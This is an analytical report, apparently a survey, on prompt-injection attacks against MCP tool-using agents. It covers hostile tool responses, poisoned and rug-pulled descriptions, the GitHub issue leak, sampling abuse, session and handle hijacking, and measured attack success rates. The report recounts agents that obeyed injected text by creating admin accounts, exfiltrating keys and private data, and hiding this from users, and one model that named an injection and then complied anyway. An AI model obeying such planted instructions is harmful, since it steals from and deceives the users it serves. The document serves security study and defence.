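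If the program fails, however, the agent adds the error message to the context so that the model can write a corrected program. Felendler and colleagues used this to attack agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The user asked for a list of people with access to door C. The model wrote a program that began by inspecting the database, and the inspection tool returned valid information before raising an error. The error message contained an instruction to create an administrator account with full access. The model's next program created the account, gave it access to the doors, and only then ran the user's query. It used only the tools the model already had and stayed inside the sandbox.

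The paper says results were consistent across the two models but gives no success rates. It also claims that the attack affects only agents that write code, because ordinary MCP agents treat errors as feedback that can't be executed. Kosman's calculator suggests that the difference is smaller, since an ordinary agent can also read a false error and call a tool it had no reason to call. The practical difference is that a program can make several calls in a row before the model or the user sees any results. A host that asks for approval of each call may catch the new administrator account, but one that approves whole programs has to find it in the code.

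In this experiment, the tools for creating users and granting access were on the same server as the tool that raised the error, so an attacker who controlled the whole server could have created the account without the agent's help. The attack is more useful to someone who controls only the source of the error message, such as one compromised tool or a service behind it.

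## How the attack differs from direct prompt injection and from poisoned tool descriptions

Kosman's calculator closely resembles one that Invariant Labs had published in April 2025. Both add two numbers and trick the agent into passing private files in a side note. Invariant's version puts the request for the files in the tool's description, which the model reads before it makes any call, while Kosman's puts it in the tool's reply. The table compares these two attacks with direct prompt injection and with hostile text that an honest server passes on.

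| | Direct prompt injection | Tool poisoning | Third-party text through an honest server | Response injection by a hostile server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | The person using the agent | Whoever controls the server | Anyone who can post where the server reads | Whoever controls the server |
| When does the model read it? | With the user's message | Before any call to the tool | After a call | After a call |
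| Can the user see it? | Yes | Often only a simplified version | At its source, or by opening the result | Usually only by opening the result |
| Can anyone inspect it before the model reads it? | Yes, as it comes in | Yes, at installation and after each change | Yes, but the source can change before the call | Only between the server's reply and the model |
| Does the attacker see the agent's arguments and adapt? | Sees the answers and can try again | Not when first writing it, though later versions can draw on earlier calls | Usually not | Yes, on every call |
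| Who is harmed? | The service's operator, or people whose data the agent can reach | The user | The user | The user |

### When the user is the attacker

Direct prompt injection does more damage when the model has tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that an isolated chatbot might only produce embarrassing text, while an agent with tools can delete files or send emails.

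Suppose a customer tries to talk an airline's public booking agent into a refund that the rules forbid. The airline is the victim, and the whole attack passes through the box where the customer types. A filter on that box is therefore in the right place, but it may still miss an attack spread over several messages, which *MCP-38* lists as one variant.

In response injection, the user's message is harmless, such as a request to add 2 and 3, and a filter on user input would correctly let it through. The hostile text arrives later, from a server the user has already approved. A user who pastes in hostile text that someone else wrote is a borderline case, because the user is the victim but an input filter could still catch the text.

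### Poisoned descriptions

The name "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). It gives the example of a calculator tool whose description tells the model to read the user's SSH key and Cursor's configuration file, which often contains credentials for other servers. The description claims that the tool won't work unless the model passes both in the side note argument. It also tells the model to hide this from the user by explaining the arithmetic.

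The agent complied when Invariant tried this in Cursor. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary, and even its expanded view left out the key.

A poisoned tool can do harm without the agent calling it. In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a hostile server with another calculator. According to the calculator's description, all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked for an email to someone else, the agent sent it to the attacker. The conversation log showed only a trusted tool in use, and the changed recipient appeared only in the arguments of the call.

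*Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, calls poisoning tool descriptions "line jumping" because the server influences the model before anyone has used its tools. Response injection is more demanding in this respect, because the attacker has to offer a tool that the agent will call.

Trail of Bits' follow-up, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, describes a hostile tool that poses as a spellchecker. Its description includes an instruction to send the tool the entire conversation whenever the words "thank you" appear. When the user thanks the assistant during a normal chat, the server receives the conversation so far as an argument to an ordinary tool call. The attacker doesn't need a separate channel to collect the stolen data, because the server receives whatever the agent sends to its tools. Response injection has the same advantage, which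 Kosman's calculator used to collect the private key.

Trail of Bits suggests that an attacker could replace "thank you" with a pattern such as a bank account number or a cloud access key. In tool poisoning, the attacker has to write that condition in the description, where a scanner or a careful reader can find it. A server that uses response injection can check the arguments for the same pattern in its own code, which outsiders can't read if the server is remote. But that code can only search what the agent sends it, whereas a poisoned description can make the model search the whole conversation.

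The two attacks also work together. The spellchecker's description includes an order to follow any instructions the tool returns, which prepares the model for a hostile response. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 114 malicious test servers, built for the study, that attack through different components, such as descriptions, responses and source code. In some, a description directs the model to a second tool, whose response directs it to take the harmful action. Attacks that combined components often had higher success rates than attacks through a single one. Removing a poisoned description may therefore weaken a hostile response without making the server safe.

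Neither Invariant nor Trail of Bits reports how often the models complied, so their posts establish only that these attacks can work.

### Descriptions that change after approval

A tool description is fixed text, so a client can store a copy or a hash of it when the user approves it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash. The client can recompute the hash each time it loads the description and stop if it doesn't match the stored one. Invariant Labs recommends this kind of pinning, and Trail of Bits recommends alerting the user whenever a description changes.

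The check targets "rug pulls", in which a server offers a harmless description and replaces it after approval. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates one against a user who has also connected a trusted WhatsApp server. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes the steps. The hostile server first offers a fact-of-the-day tool. It later replaces the tool's description with one that redirects the user's outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker, along with earlier messages. Some clients showed the user the original description but did not notify them when it changed.

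A campaign in August 2026 used the same idea outside a laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report from the security vendor Pillar Security, describes a server that offers to format and summarise text. The server counts each client's tool calls and, after the third, returns new tool descriptions that direct the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. Someone who tries each of its two tools once will therefore see nothing wrong.

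The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing configuration changes to public software projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 such proposals in 74 minutes. None had been merged through GitHub's own mechanism when Pillar reviewed them, and Fogel doesn't identify any victims. A client that compared fingerprints would have detected the switch. Fogel recommends that clients that detect such a change ask for approval again before the new description can influence sensitive actions.

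Pinning shows that a description has changed, but not whether either version is safe. Honest servers also update their descriptions, so some alerts will be false alarms. Users may also misjudge the first version. *Beyond the Protocol* reports that 20 people using a mock marketplace with four malicious servers and eight harmless ones consistently struggled to identify the malicious ones. The researchers also uploaded a test server to three real marketplaces, and all three accepted it. This is only weak evidence of poor vetting, because the server contained no working malicious function and its documentation disclosed this.

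Defenders can't pin a response in this way. The weather server is supposed to return something different tomorrow, so they have no approved version to compare its reply with. Pinning the description doesn't help either, because Kosman's calculator never changes its description. Defenders have to judge each response by its content before the model produces its next output.

Users can test a server's responses before installing it. Connor, a detector built by Huang and colleagues, calls a server's tools in a simulated host and looks for behaviour that doesn't fit each tool's purpose. It found two malicious servers among 1,672 from public marketplaces. Like any test before installation, it can miss a server that behaves normally until it has a worthwhile target.

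### Hostile text from an honest server

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the attacker controls no server. The user has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and owns one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on the public repository, and the attacker posts one that asks for information about the project's author.

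The user then asks the agent to look at the open issues. In Invariant's demonstration, Claude 4 Opus read the hostile issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked information included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant points out that many users choose "always allow".

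The server's code had no flaw. It returned the text of the issue, as the user wanted. Invariant concludes that GitHub can't fix the problem by changing only the server.

This attacker has much less information than one who runs a server. They have to write the issue in advance, without knowing whose agent will read it or what the user will have asked. If the agent ignores it, they may never find out. Part of Felendler and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection is that the attacker doesn't interact with the model directly. A hostile server comes close to direct interaction, because an agent may call it many times in one task. The server can read the arguments of each call and try a different pretext if the last one failed.

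The attacker who wrote the issue also needed a way to get the data out, which is why the agent had to open a public pull request. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes the case as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A hostile server provides both the instructions and the way out, so the attack needs only an agent that can reach private data.

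One defence Invariant suggests is a rule limiting the agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the GitHub attack, because the agent could not have moved from the public repository to a private one. It would not stop Kosman's calculator, which gets a local file through a call to the calculator itself. A rule against that attack would have to restrict what the agent may send to the calculator.

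### Do instructions written for results fail in descriptions?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, write that earlier injection methods are largely ineffective when their instructions are moved from tool results into tool descriptions. They conclude that tool poisoning is a separate class of threat, "more challenging" than injection through results.

*MCP-ITP* cites only one source for this claim, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoned descriptions that shares two authors with *MCP-ITP*. In a small experiment, the *MCPTox* researchers took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that places them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. They tested these on one model, Qwen3-8b, with its reasoning mode on and off. The moved instructions succeeded in 0.1% of cases with reasoning and 0.0% without it. Instructions written for descriptions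 succeeded in 41.8% of cases with reasoning and 14% without it.

The experiment shows that these particular instructions don't work in tool descriptions on Qwen3-8b. It doesn't show whether they work less well there than in tool results, because the researchers didn't run them as tool results on the same model, where the instructions might also have failed. The researchers also didn't test instructions from other benchmarks, so the general statement in *MCP-ITP* goes well beyond the evidence.

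Wang and colleagues hypothesize two explanations. The first is that a tool result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many that the model read earlier. The second is that the InjecAgent instructions state only an action, whereas an effective poisoned description also specifies when and why to perform it. An attacker may be able to do little about position, but can add a missing condition with one more sentence.

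The two calculators suggest that wording matters a good deal. Both use the pretext that the tool can't add the numbers until it has a private file, and this worked in a description for Invariant and in a response for Kosman. In Syed and Yasaei's comparison, identical text succeeded far more often in descriptions than in tool outputs, which suggests that descriptions are not the harder place to attack. The evidence supports only the conclusion that attackers have to adapt their text to where the model will read it. A good score on a benchmark of hostile results is therefore weak evidence of protection from hostile descriptions, and vice versa.

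An attacker who poisons a tool description has to tailor it in advance, without seeing the user's real requests. Li and colleagues automate this with three models. One writes candidate descriptions, another judges whether they look malicious, and the third tests them on made-up user requests. A server that answers a call can adapt its text to the arguments it has just received.

### Is response injection a separate kind of attack?

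Sources classify hostile responses differently. *Beyond the Protocol* at one point includes them in tool poisoning, along with hostile descriptions. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates tool poisoning from indirect injection through tool outputs, but describes the latter as text from an untrusted outside source. That description fits the GitHub issue better than a server that writes its own hostile reply. Invariant calls tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection.

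Willison doubts that these vulnerabilities are specific to MCP. He argues that they exist whenever a model has tools and can read untrusted input. For example, an attacker could exploit the WhatsApp server in Invariant's demonstration without any hostile server, by sending the user a message with instructions for the agent. A related objection is that a user who installs a hostile tool is already at risk, whatever text the tool sends to the model.

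Willison is right about the mechanism. The model reads hostile text in a tool result and may act on it, regardless of whether a stranger or the server's developer wrote it. Defences that work on the text or on the agent's permissions can therefore help in both cases.

The objection about hostile tools is strongest for unrestricted local servers, which can steal files without the model's help, and weaker for remote servers, which need that help. Huang and colleagues compare malicious MCP servers with ordinary malicious software packages, which have to run harmful code to do damage. A malicious MCP server can get the model to misuse the host's built-in file and command tools, and so compromise a system without running harmful code of its own.

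Who controls the server still matters to a defender, because it determines which parts of a response are trustworthy. GitHub's server could label the text of an issue as written by an outsider, and a host could then treat that text with more caution. A hostile server can put any label on its own instructions, and it also controls the error flag, the annotations and the structured data. The author of a GitHub issue usually controls only some of the text in an otherwise legitimate result.

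Vetting servers can also help against a hostile server, but it would not stop the attack through the GitHub issue, because a company that uses GitHub would almost certainly approve GitHub's own server. *Log-To-Leak* (2026), a study of injection through tool metadata, assumes that the user has enabled a hostile server and acknowledges that installation reviews and lists of permitted tools can limit such attacks. These measures can also keep out a server that would return hostile responses, if the reviewer recognises it.

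The clean-up also differs. After the GitHub attack, the user can delete the issue, close the pull request and keep using the server, though this doesn't undo any leak that has already happened. After an attack by a hostile server, the user has to remove the server and assume that the attacker has kept every argument the agent ever sent to that server, including those from calls that returned correct answers.

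## Server requests inside a response, and messages injected into another user's session

In the attacks described so far, the hostile text arrives as the result of a call the agent made. MCP also lets a server answer a call with a request of its own, which a hostile server can misuse. Until July 2026, remote servers could also keep long-lived sessions with their clients, which let an outsider who ran no server inject a message into someone else's agent's session.

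### Sampling and elicitation

Sampling lets a server request text from the client's model. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of a tool that summarises a file. Instead of using its own summarising code, the server sends a prompt to the client, the user's model writes the summary, and the server returns it. The server's developer doesn't need a model, and the user pays for the generated text.

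The server writes the request's list of messages, labels each one as coming from the user or the assistant, and can include a system prompt. Its text can therefore reach the model where text from the user or the host's developer normally appears, instead of in a tool result. The server can also use an optional field to ask the client to add context from that server or from all connected servers, though both settings are now deprecated.

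The client can refuse or edit a sampling request. The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2024 recommends that a person always be able to deny one, and that applications let users edit the prompt and review the generated text before the server receives it. These are recommendations, so a client that skips the review still follows the protocol.

Elicitation is a server's request for input from the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the client shows a message and a few simple fields, such as a text box or a list of choices. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page to enter a password or make a payment, so this information doesn't pass through the client. The model doesn't need to read the question in either mode. A deceptive elicitation is therefore closer to ordinary phishing than to response injection, unless the host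 lets the model fill in forms for the user.

### Unit 42's attacks through sampling

Unit 42 built a malicious server with a tool for summarising code and connected it to a widely used but unnamed coding assistant. When the user asked for a summary of a source file, the server added a hidden instruction to its sampling request. Unit 42 demonstrated three versions of this attack.

Following one instruction, the model wrote a fictional story after the summary, generating roughly 1,000 extra words at the user's expense. The user saw only the summary because this assistant condenses tool output before displaying it. Unit 42 notes that other hosts might show the full text.

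Another told the model to include in its answer an instruction to talk like a pirate. The answer became part of the conversation, and the assistant replied to the user's next question in pirate speak. The server probably didn't need sampling for this. It receives the generated text before it returns its tool result, so it could have written the same instruction into the result. Text in the model's own style may be more persuasive, as Ye and colleagues found with forged reasoning, but Unit 42 didn't compare the two methods.

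In the last test, the hostile server told the model to call a file-writing tool, and the assistant saved a file on the user's computer. Its reply mentioned the file in the middle of the summary, where most users would miss it. The test shows that sampling can cause a tool call the user didn't request. It doesn't show that an attacker can reach another server's tools, because the hostile server supplied the file-writing tool itself. Unit 42 points out, however, that a common file system server could have supplied the same tool.

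All three attacks had harmless payloads and ran in one assistant, and Unit 42 doesn't report how often they worked. It recommends limiting the length of generated text according to the task and how often a server can make requests, and asking the user to approve any resulting tool call. A length limit would have cut the story short, and an approval prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the file from being written.

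### What the input-required result changes

Before July 2026, a server could send the client a sampling or elicitation request as a separate message over an open connection. In the new version, it has to put the request in its reply to a call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the exchange:

1. The client sends a tool call.
2. The server replies with an input-required result. This usually contains one or more requests, and it can also contain a string called `requestState`, in which the server stores its progress. The reply ends the call.
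3. The client collects the answers, from the user for elicitation or from the model for sampling.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new number, with the answers and an unchanged copy of `requestState`.
5. The server returns the finished result or asks for more input.

Servers may now make requests only while handling a call, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate. Earlier versions only recommended this. The new design also removes the separate channel for such requests, so the protection doesn't depend on a hostile server obeying the rule. A server can't prompt the user until the agent calls it, and the user can trace each question to a particular call.

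The change would have done little against Unit 42's attacks. Each began when the user asked for a summary and the agent called the tool, so the server could have put the same sampling request in an input-required result. According to *Deprecated features*, part of the protocol's Python SDK documentation, the new result still carries requests in the old formats, and the client handles them with the same code. A client that passed sampling requests to the model without asking the user will presumably still do so. A client can avoid the problem by not declaring support for sampling, because it can then reject any sampling request as a breach of the protocol.

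A hostile server can ask the user a plausible question in the middle of a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the booking server asks for an email address and a date of birth to hold the seat. An honest server might ask for the same details. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to show which server is asking, let users change their answers before sending them, and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. It also forbids servers to use forms to ask for passwords, API keys or payment credentials. A hostile server can ignore that rule, and the client may not recognise a request for a password worded as something else.

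In URL mode, the client must show the full web address and get the user's consent before opening it. It must also open the page so that neither the client nor the model can read what the user types. This protects credentials when the server is honest, but if a hostile server sends the user to a fake login form, it also prevents any filter in the client from checking what the form collects. The user then has only the address by which to judge the page.

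A link from an honest server can be dangerous too. In the specification's example, Alice asks a server to connect to an outside account and receives an authorisation link. She tricks Bob, another user of the server, into opening the link and completing the authorisation. Unless the server checks who opened the link, Alice gets access to Bob's outside account.

Declining a question may not stop the server from asking again each time the client retries the call. Körbächer (2026) points out in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that nothing in the protocol prevents a server from doing this forever. He advises server developers to count the rounds and stop at a limit. A hostile server won't, so the client needs its own limit.

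Sampling is being phased out. The Model Context Protocol proposal to deprecate it cites low adoption and the difficulty of implementing it correctly, with human approval and security checks. The protocol's release post promises that sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, so it could be removed in July 2027 at the earliest. The protocol's *Sampling* page tells developers using the TypeScript kit to have the server call a model provider directly with its own key. The server's developer then pays for the text, and the server's prompt never reaches the user's model, though its tool results still do.

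Clients that support 2025 versions of the protocol may still accept unprompted requests over those connections. A hostile server could presumably claim to support only an old version so that it can send such requests.

### A message delivered by an honest server

Under the older versions, a remote server could give each client a session identifier, a string that the client sent with every later request. A busy service often runs several copies of its server, and these copies may share a queue of messages waiting for clients. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an outsider could exploit this arrangement, in an attack it calls "session hijack prompt injection":

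1. The victim's client connects to copy A of the server and receives a session identifier.
2. The attacker obtains or guesses the identifier and sends copy B a message containing hostile text, using the victim's identifier.
3. Copy B puts the message in the shared queue under that identifier.
4. Copy A checks the queue for messages with the identifier and finds the attacker's.
5. Copy A sends it to the victim's client.
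6. The client acts on it.

Neither copy of the server is malicious. The victim has connected to the right service and the message arrives over that connection, so neither vetting the server nor verifying its identity would prevent the attack. The flaw is that copy B accepts the identifier as proof of who sent the message.

The guidance describes two variants. In the first, the attacker exploits a feature of older versions of the protocol that let a client reconnect after an interruption and collect any responses it had missed. An attacker could make a request with the victim's identifier and disconnect before the response arrived, and the victim's client might then collect that response. In the second, the attacker makes a call that changes the server's list of tools. The server would then notify the victim's client, which could end up with tools the user didn't know were enabled.

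An attacker with a stolen identifier could instead impersonate the victim to the server, which is the more familiar kind of session hijacking. The server then sends its replies to the attacker, whereas in the injection attack it sends them to the victim.

### Predictable identifiers in oatpp-mcp

JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a real case in oatpp-mcp, software that adds MCP to the C++ web framework Oat++. The software used the memory address of each session's data as the session identifier. Programs often reuse memory addresses they have finished with, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, record their identifiers, and wait for the server to assign one of them to another user.

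The attacker could then send requests under the victim's identifier, and the server would send its replies down the victim's open connection. The attack doesn't require a second copy of the server or a shared queue. Most clients accept a reply only if it has a number they expect, but they often number their requests upwards from a low number, so the attacker could send many requests with low numbers until one matched.

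JFrog, a software security company, demonstrated this with a Claude client and a test server that returned the names of Python packages. The user asked for an image-processing package while the attacker flooded the server with requests. Claude presented the attacker's package, and the client discarded the genuine reply. A user or an agent that installed it would have run the attacker's code.

This attacker has less freedom than one who runs a server, because they can inject only text that the honest server will return. JFrog's attacker needed only a false answer. To deliver a detailed instruction, the attacker would probably need a tool that repeats or retrieves text they chose.

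The attack works only when oatpp-mcp communicates over HTTP with server-sent events, an older way of streaming messages to a client, and the attacker can reach the server over the network. JFrog's accompanying advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the severity as medium (6.8 out of 10), lists every version as affected, and supplies no mitigation. The attack has been demonstrated on a test server. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from the day of publication, which recorded no exploitation.

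The official guidance requires servers that use authorisation to verify every incoming request, and forbids all servers from using a session as proof of identity. It also requires session identifiers that an attacker can't predict. JFrog recommends at least 128 bits of randomness, which gives about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. That makes guessing impractical but doesn't help if an identifier leaks.

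To limit the damage from a leak, the guidance recommends storing each message under both the session identifier and a user identifier taken from the verified login. Copy B would then store the attacker's message under the attacker's own user identifier, so copy A wouldn't find it when looking for the victim's messages. This works only for servers with logins. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, VentureBeat, 2026) cites a late-April scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet, and notes that the protocol doesn't require authentication by default. JFrog's advice that clients use unpredictable request numbers would help even without a login.

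### From sessions to visible handles

The July 2026 version removed sessions and the ability to resume a broken connection and collect missed messages, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. If a connection breaks, the client has to send its request again. A server also can no longer change its tool list as a side effect of another call. Together, these changes remove the official attack sequence and both of its variants, but only for connections that use the new version. The older transport that oatpp-mcp uses is now deprecated but won't be removed for at least a year.

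Sessions were removed mainly because clients had never agreed on what a session was, rather than for security, according to the proposal for the change, *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026). ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. If a shop's server kept one basket per session, it would lose the basket between calls in ChatGPT and share it between separate conversations in a desktop application. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that such sharing can let instructions from one conversation influence another, even without an attacker.

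A server that needs to keep state between calls can now return a handle, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The old session identifier travelled in a message header, which the model didn't need to see. The model can only use a handle that is in its context, so response injection can target it. A hostile weather server could tell the agent to include the basket's handle in its next call, much as Kosman's calculator requested a private key. Kale calls this "handle hijacking" and warns that an attacker could read a handle or insert one.

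What an attacker can do with a stolen handle depends on the server that issued it. Alexander recommends that a server with logins check on every call whether the user is allowed to use the handle. If it does, an attacker with a different account can't use a stolen handle, just as a stranger can't open a private Google document by knowing its address. A server without logins can check only the handle itself, so anyone who has it can use it until it expires. Alexander recommends giving such handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

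The protocol doesn't enforce any of this advice, so Kale is right that the responsibility has moved to application developers. But his claim that a handle obtained through prompt injection "is a valid credential" holds only for servers that don't check who is using the handle. Passing handles through the model isn't new. Alexander notes that the official servers of GitHub, Notion and Stripe already return identifiers for the model to use in later calls.

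Checking that a user is allowed to use a handle doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing it. If a hostile reply causes the agent to pay for the wrong basket, the shop's server still receives a valid handle from an authorized user.

The `requestState` string also leaves the server's records with the client. In Körbächer's example, a server stores a note that it is at step 1 of deleting three files and is waiting for confirmation. A malicious client changes the note to step 2 and substitutes a different file, and a server that doesn't check the note deletes that file without confirmation. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker had written it, and to use cryptography to detect changes wherever these could affect permissions or actions. The server is the victim of this attack, but the string could also be a target for response injection.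 Körbächer warns that some applications may copy it into the conversation, where a hostile reply could get the agent to reveal it.

In *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis written for the internet company Akamai before the July release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri welcome the end of protocol sessions and unprompted requests, and warn about what developers now have to build themselves. The table compares their warnings with Kale's. The last row covers MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply interactive panels for the host to display.

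| Warning | Made by | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker guesses an identifier or alters saved state to take over another user's task | Zavodchik and colleagues | A diagram of the attack |
| Prompt injection steals or plants a handle | Kale | An argument from the design |
| A client falsely labels itself an administrator and the server believes it | Zavodchik and colleagues | An invented example |
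| A malicious script in an MCP Apps panel shows the user fake prompts or steals visible data | Zavodchik and colleagues; Kale warns of such scripts too | A diagram of the attack |

None of this evidence is a demonstration on a working server. The closest is JFrog's work on the older design, because a developer who issues predictable basket handles repeats the mistake in oatpp-mcp. An attacker who guessed a handle on a server without logins could read or change the victim's basket, and could perhaps leave hostile text in it for the agent to read later. Unlike in the older design, the attacker could not push a reply into the victim's connection.

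## How often the attack succeeds

Kosman, Invariant Labs and Unit 42 showed that a hostile server can hijack an agent, but they didn't report how many attempts it took. Several research groups have since measured success rates ranging from below 1% to above 90%. Much of the variation comes from what each group counted as a success, which models it attacked, and how much work it put into the hostile text.

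### Twelve frameworks and a planted secret

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, due to be presented at a security workshop in November 2026, tests the most recent models. It reports on every combination of 12 agent set-ups, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, 9,720 in all, run over three days in July 2026. Eleven of the set-ups were frameworks (software libraries for building agents), and the twelfth called the models directly.

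In each run, the researchers connected the agent to an honest server and a hostile one, and the user asked for something harmless. A file in the agent's workspace contained a unique secret, and in most scenarios the hostile text was meant to make the agent send data to a web address the researchers monitored.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent made a tool call that served the attacker, such as one containing the monitored address, or if that address received a request. By this definition 2,113 of the 9,215 runs with a verdict succeeded, or 22.9%. The other 505 runs failed for technical reasons or were skipped. The study also grades each success by the strongest evidence for it:

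| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a call that served the attacker | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request reached the monitored address without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the monitored address | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The success rate is therefore 22.9% if an attempted theft counts, or 2.8% if the secret has to arrive. The lower figure probably understates the danger. In most of the runs in the first row, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the hostile server's own tools. These tools only recorded the call in the experiment, but a real attacker would have received any data it contained. On the other hand, 290 runs in that row count as successes because the agent read a planted file, although it sent nothing.

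The success rate depended far more on the model than on the framework. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 1.9% against Claude Sonnet 5, 12.4% against GPT-5.5, 44.0% against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, mentioned earlier, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A monitoring system therefore can't rely on such a warning in an agent's output to mean that the agent has stopped.

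Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which ended 250 runs before the model was called. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call. Neither framework inspected the hostile text. Although most frameworks had similar averages, the same model could resist the attack noticeably better in one than in another.

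These figures mostly measure poisoned descriptions. Of the 45 scenarios, 26 put the hostile text in a tool's description, and these attacks succeeded in 27.2% of runs. The results by attack class don't list tool responses separately. The closest class is "confused deputy", which the study lists among those tested through tool responses and notifications. Attacks in this class succeeded in 25.7% of 627 runs. This is weak evidence that responses work about as well as descriptions, because the two groups of scenarios also differ in other ways.

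The researchers based the scenarios on published techniques and used the same wording for every model. They acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. A model that resists familiar wording could still be vulnerable to a new attack.

### Hostile replies refined by trial and error

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, tested attacks that improve between attempts. (This is a different team from the one behind *MCP-ITP*, despite the shared surnames.) In the first of two stages, they test names and descriptions for a hostile tool and keep those that get the agent to call it most often. In the second, a language model writes a reply for the tool to return, and the researchers run the agent and record what it does. A model then diagnoses where the attack failed and, in a separate request, rewrites the tool and its reply accordingly. The process repeats for up to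 ten rounds and costs about $3 for each combination of task and goal.

The attacker needs to run a copy of the agent, or a similar one, to practise on, but doesn't need access to the victim model's internals. In most of the experiments, the practice agent used GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

The researchers measured how often the attack achieved each of three goals: getting an API key from a file and passing it to a tool, adding a server of the attacker's choice to the user's MCP configuration, and making the user's task fail. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded each run on a four-point scale, and only the top grade, for a fully achieved goal, counted as success.

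| Goal | Fixed reply, GLM-4.6 | Refined reply, GLM-4.6 | Same refined reply, average of four other models | Of which GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal an API key | 4.9% | 65.9% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Add a server to the configuration | 0% | 64.3% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Make the task fail | 9.8% | 92.9% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| Average | 4.9% | 74.4% | 24.5% | 7.3% |

The tools with fixed replies had names and descriptions optimised by an earlier method, and GLM-4.6 called them in about three-quarters of tasks, so their low success rate isn't mainly due to agents ignoring them. When the agent called the tool, the attack stole the key about 7% of the time with the fixed reply and about 69% with the refined one. Li and colleagues point out that the names and descriptions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reply. Still, a difference this large suggests that a test with fixed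 text can make a model look much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps refining the reply.

GPT-5 called the hostile tool in about 65% to 76% of tasks but never revealed the key or changed the configuration. The researchers had refined the replies only against GLM-4.6, so these results don't show how GPT-5 would respond to replies refined against it.

The 74.4% average applies to an attacker who knows the user's task. The method wrote and refined each reply for a particular user task, then tested it on the same task. A real server receives the arguments of a call but normally not the user's full request. The researchers also tested new requests, but only to see whether the agent would call the tool, not whether the replies still worked. The agent called the tool in 74% to 90% of these cases, depending on the model.

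The sample is also small. The benchmark has 95 tasks, but the published percentages are consistent with roughly 40 tasks per goal, and zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The figures for making a task fail are especially uncertain. Without any attack, GLM-4.6 failed about 32% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 24%, so the grading model had to decide which failures the hostile tool had caused.

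The study also measured a fourth kind of attack, in which the tool runs up the user's bill by making the agent call it repeatedly. The attack raised the average cost of a task to 32.4 times normal on GLM-4.6 and 2.7 times normal on the other four models.

### The same models attacked through replies and descriptions

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, released in October 2025, is older but separates attacks in tool replies from those in tool descriptions. Its researchers ran 2,000 attack cases, built from 65 user tasks, on ten models. For most attacks, they judged success by checking the agent's workspace afterwards, for example to see whether a file had changed, so an agent that promised to change the file but didn't would count as having resisted.

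In two of the benchmark's attacks, all the hostile text is in the tool's reply, disguised as a user message in one and as an error in the other. The table compares them with an attack whose instructions are in the tool's description.

| Model | Fake user message in reply | False error in reply | Instruction in description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.8% | 64.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.6% | 66.6% | 1.0% |
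| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.6% | 85.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.9% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 48.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 45.7% | 39.2% | 20.2% |

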